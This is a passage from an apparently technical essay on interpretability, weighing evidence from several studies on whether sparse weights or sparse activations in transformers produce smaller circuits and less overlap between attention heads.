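None of these experiments compared head overlap between sparse and dense models. Gao and colleagues counted edges, and the number of edges can fall without any reduction in overlap. For example, if each node in a 30-node circuit connects to one other node instead of 16, the number of edges falls 16-fold, from 480 to 30, but all 30 nodes remain.

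The number of edges in the smallest sufficient circuit is also a poor measure of how many duplicate heads a model has. If five heads could each do a job alone, the smallest circuit would include only one of them, the same as if the other four did not exist. Duplicates enlarge the circuit only when the task needs the sum of their outputs.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that fewer connections are enough. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they took a weight matrix *W* from a finished model and approximated it as the product of two sparse matrices:

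$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. In the first experiment, replacing one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small with the product *AB* barely changed the model's predictions. Circuits through *AB* needed fewer edges than circuits through other, equally accurate kinds of replacement.

The control split the same matrix exactly into two dense ones. Circuits in this dense version needed more edges, so the improvement came from the sparse connections rather than from splitting the matrix. GPT-2's attention heads were unchanged throughout, including any duplicates and backups. The circuits covered only the replaced matrix, but they show that edge counts can fall while the overlap between heads stays the same.

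Pruning an image model gave a similar result. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer, retrained it, and found the circuits behind its decisions about 100 kinds of object. Zhang limited the amplification from normalisation that Drori had identified, and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original's. Deleting 70% or 90% of the weights evenly would shrink any fixed set of connections by about 3.3 or 10 times, so the circuits shrank only about as much as the model did.

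The circuits did not shrink when measured in nodes. The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and those of four pruned models contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. The combined count of attention heads and feed-forward neurons did not fall either. However, Zhang pruned a model that had already learned its task. A model that is sparse for much of its training has more opportunity to develop a different structure, and the 12-node circuit for closing strings suggests that this may happen.

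Limiting how many neurons are active at once can also produce small circuits, even with dense weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. They tested 15 predictions in a model trained on children's stories. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Both the restriction and the circuit sizes cover only feed-forward neurons, so the model's eight attention heads per layer could overlap as much as in any other transformer.

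Yan and colleagues also report a result that could mean sparse training leaves substitutes in place. They pretrained a sparse model of GPT-2 small's size, with about 68% of its main weights at zero, and searched it for circuits on four tasks. On two of them, the name task and completing code documentation, ablating the circuit barely lowered the model's score or raised it. Duplicate or backup heads outside the circuit would produce this result, and GPT-2 has well-known backups for the name task. But the model may have been poor at both tasks, since it had trained on only 2.9 billion tokens, or the search may have selected the wrong parts. The model was also far less sparse than those in which Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were necessary.
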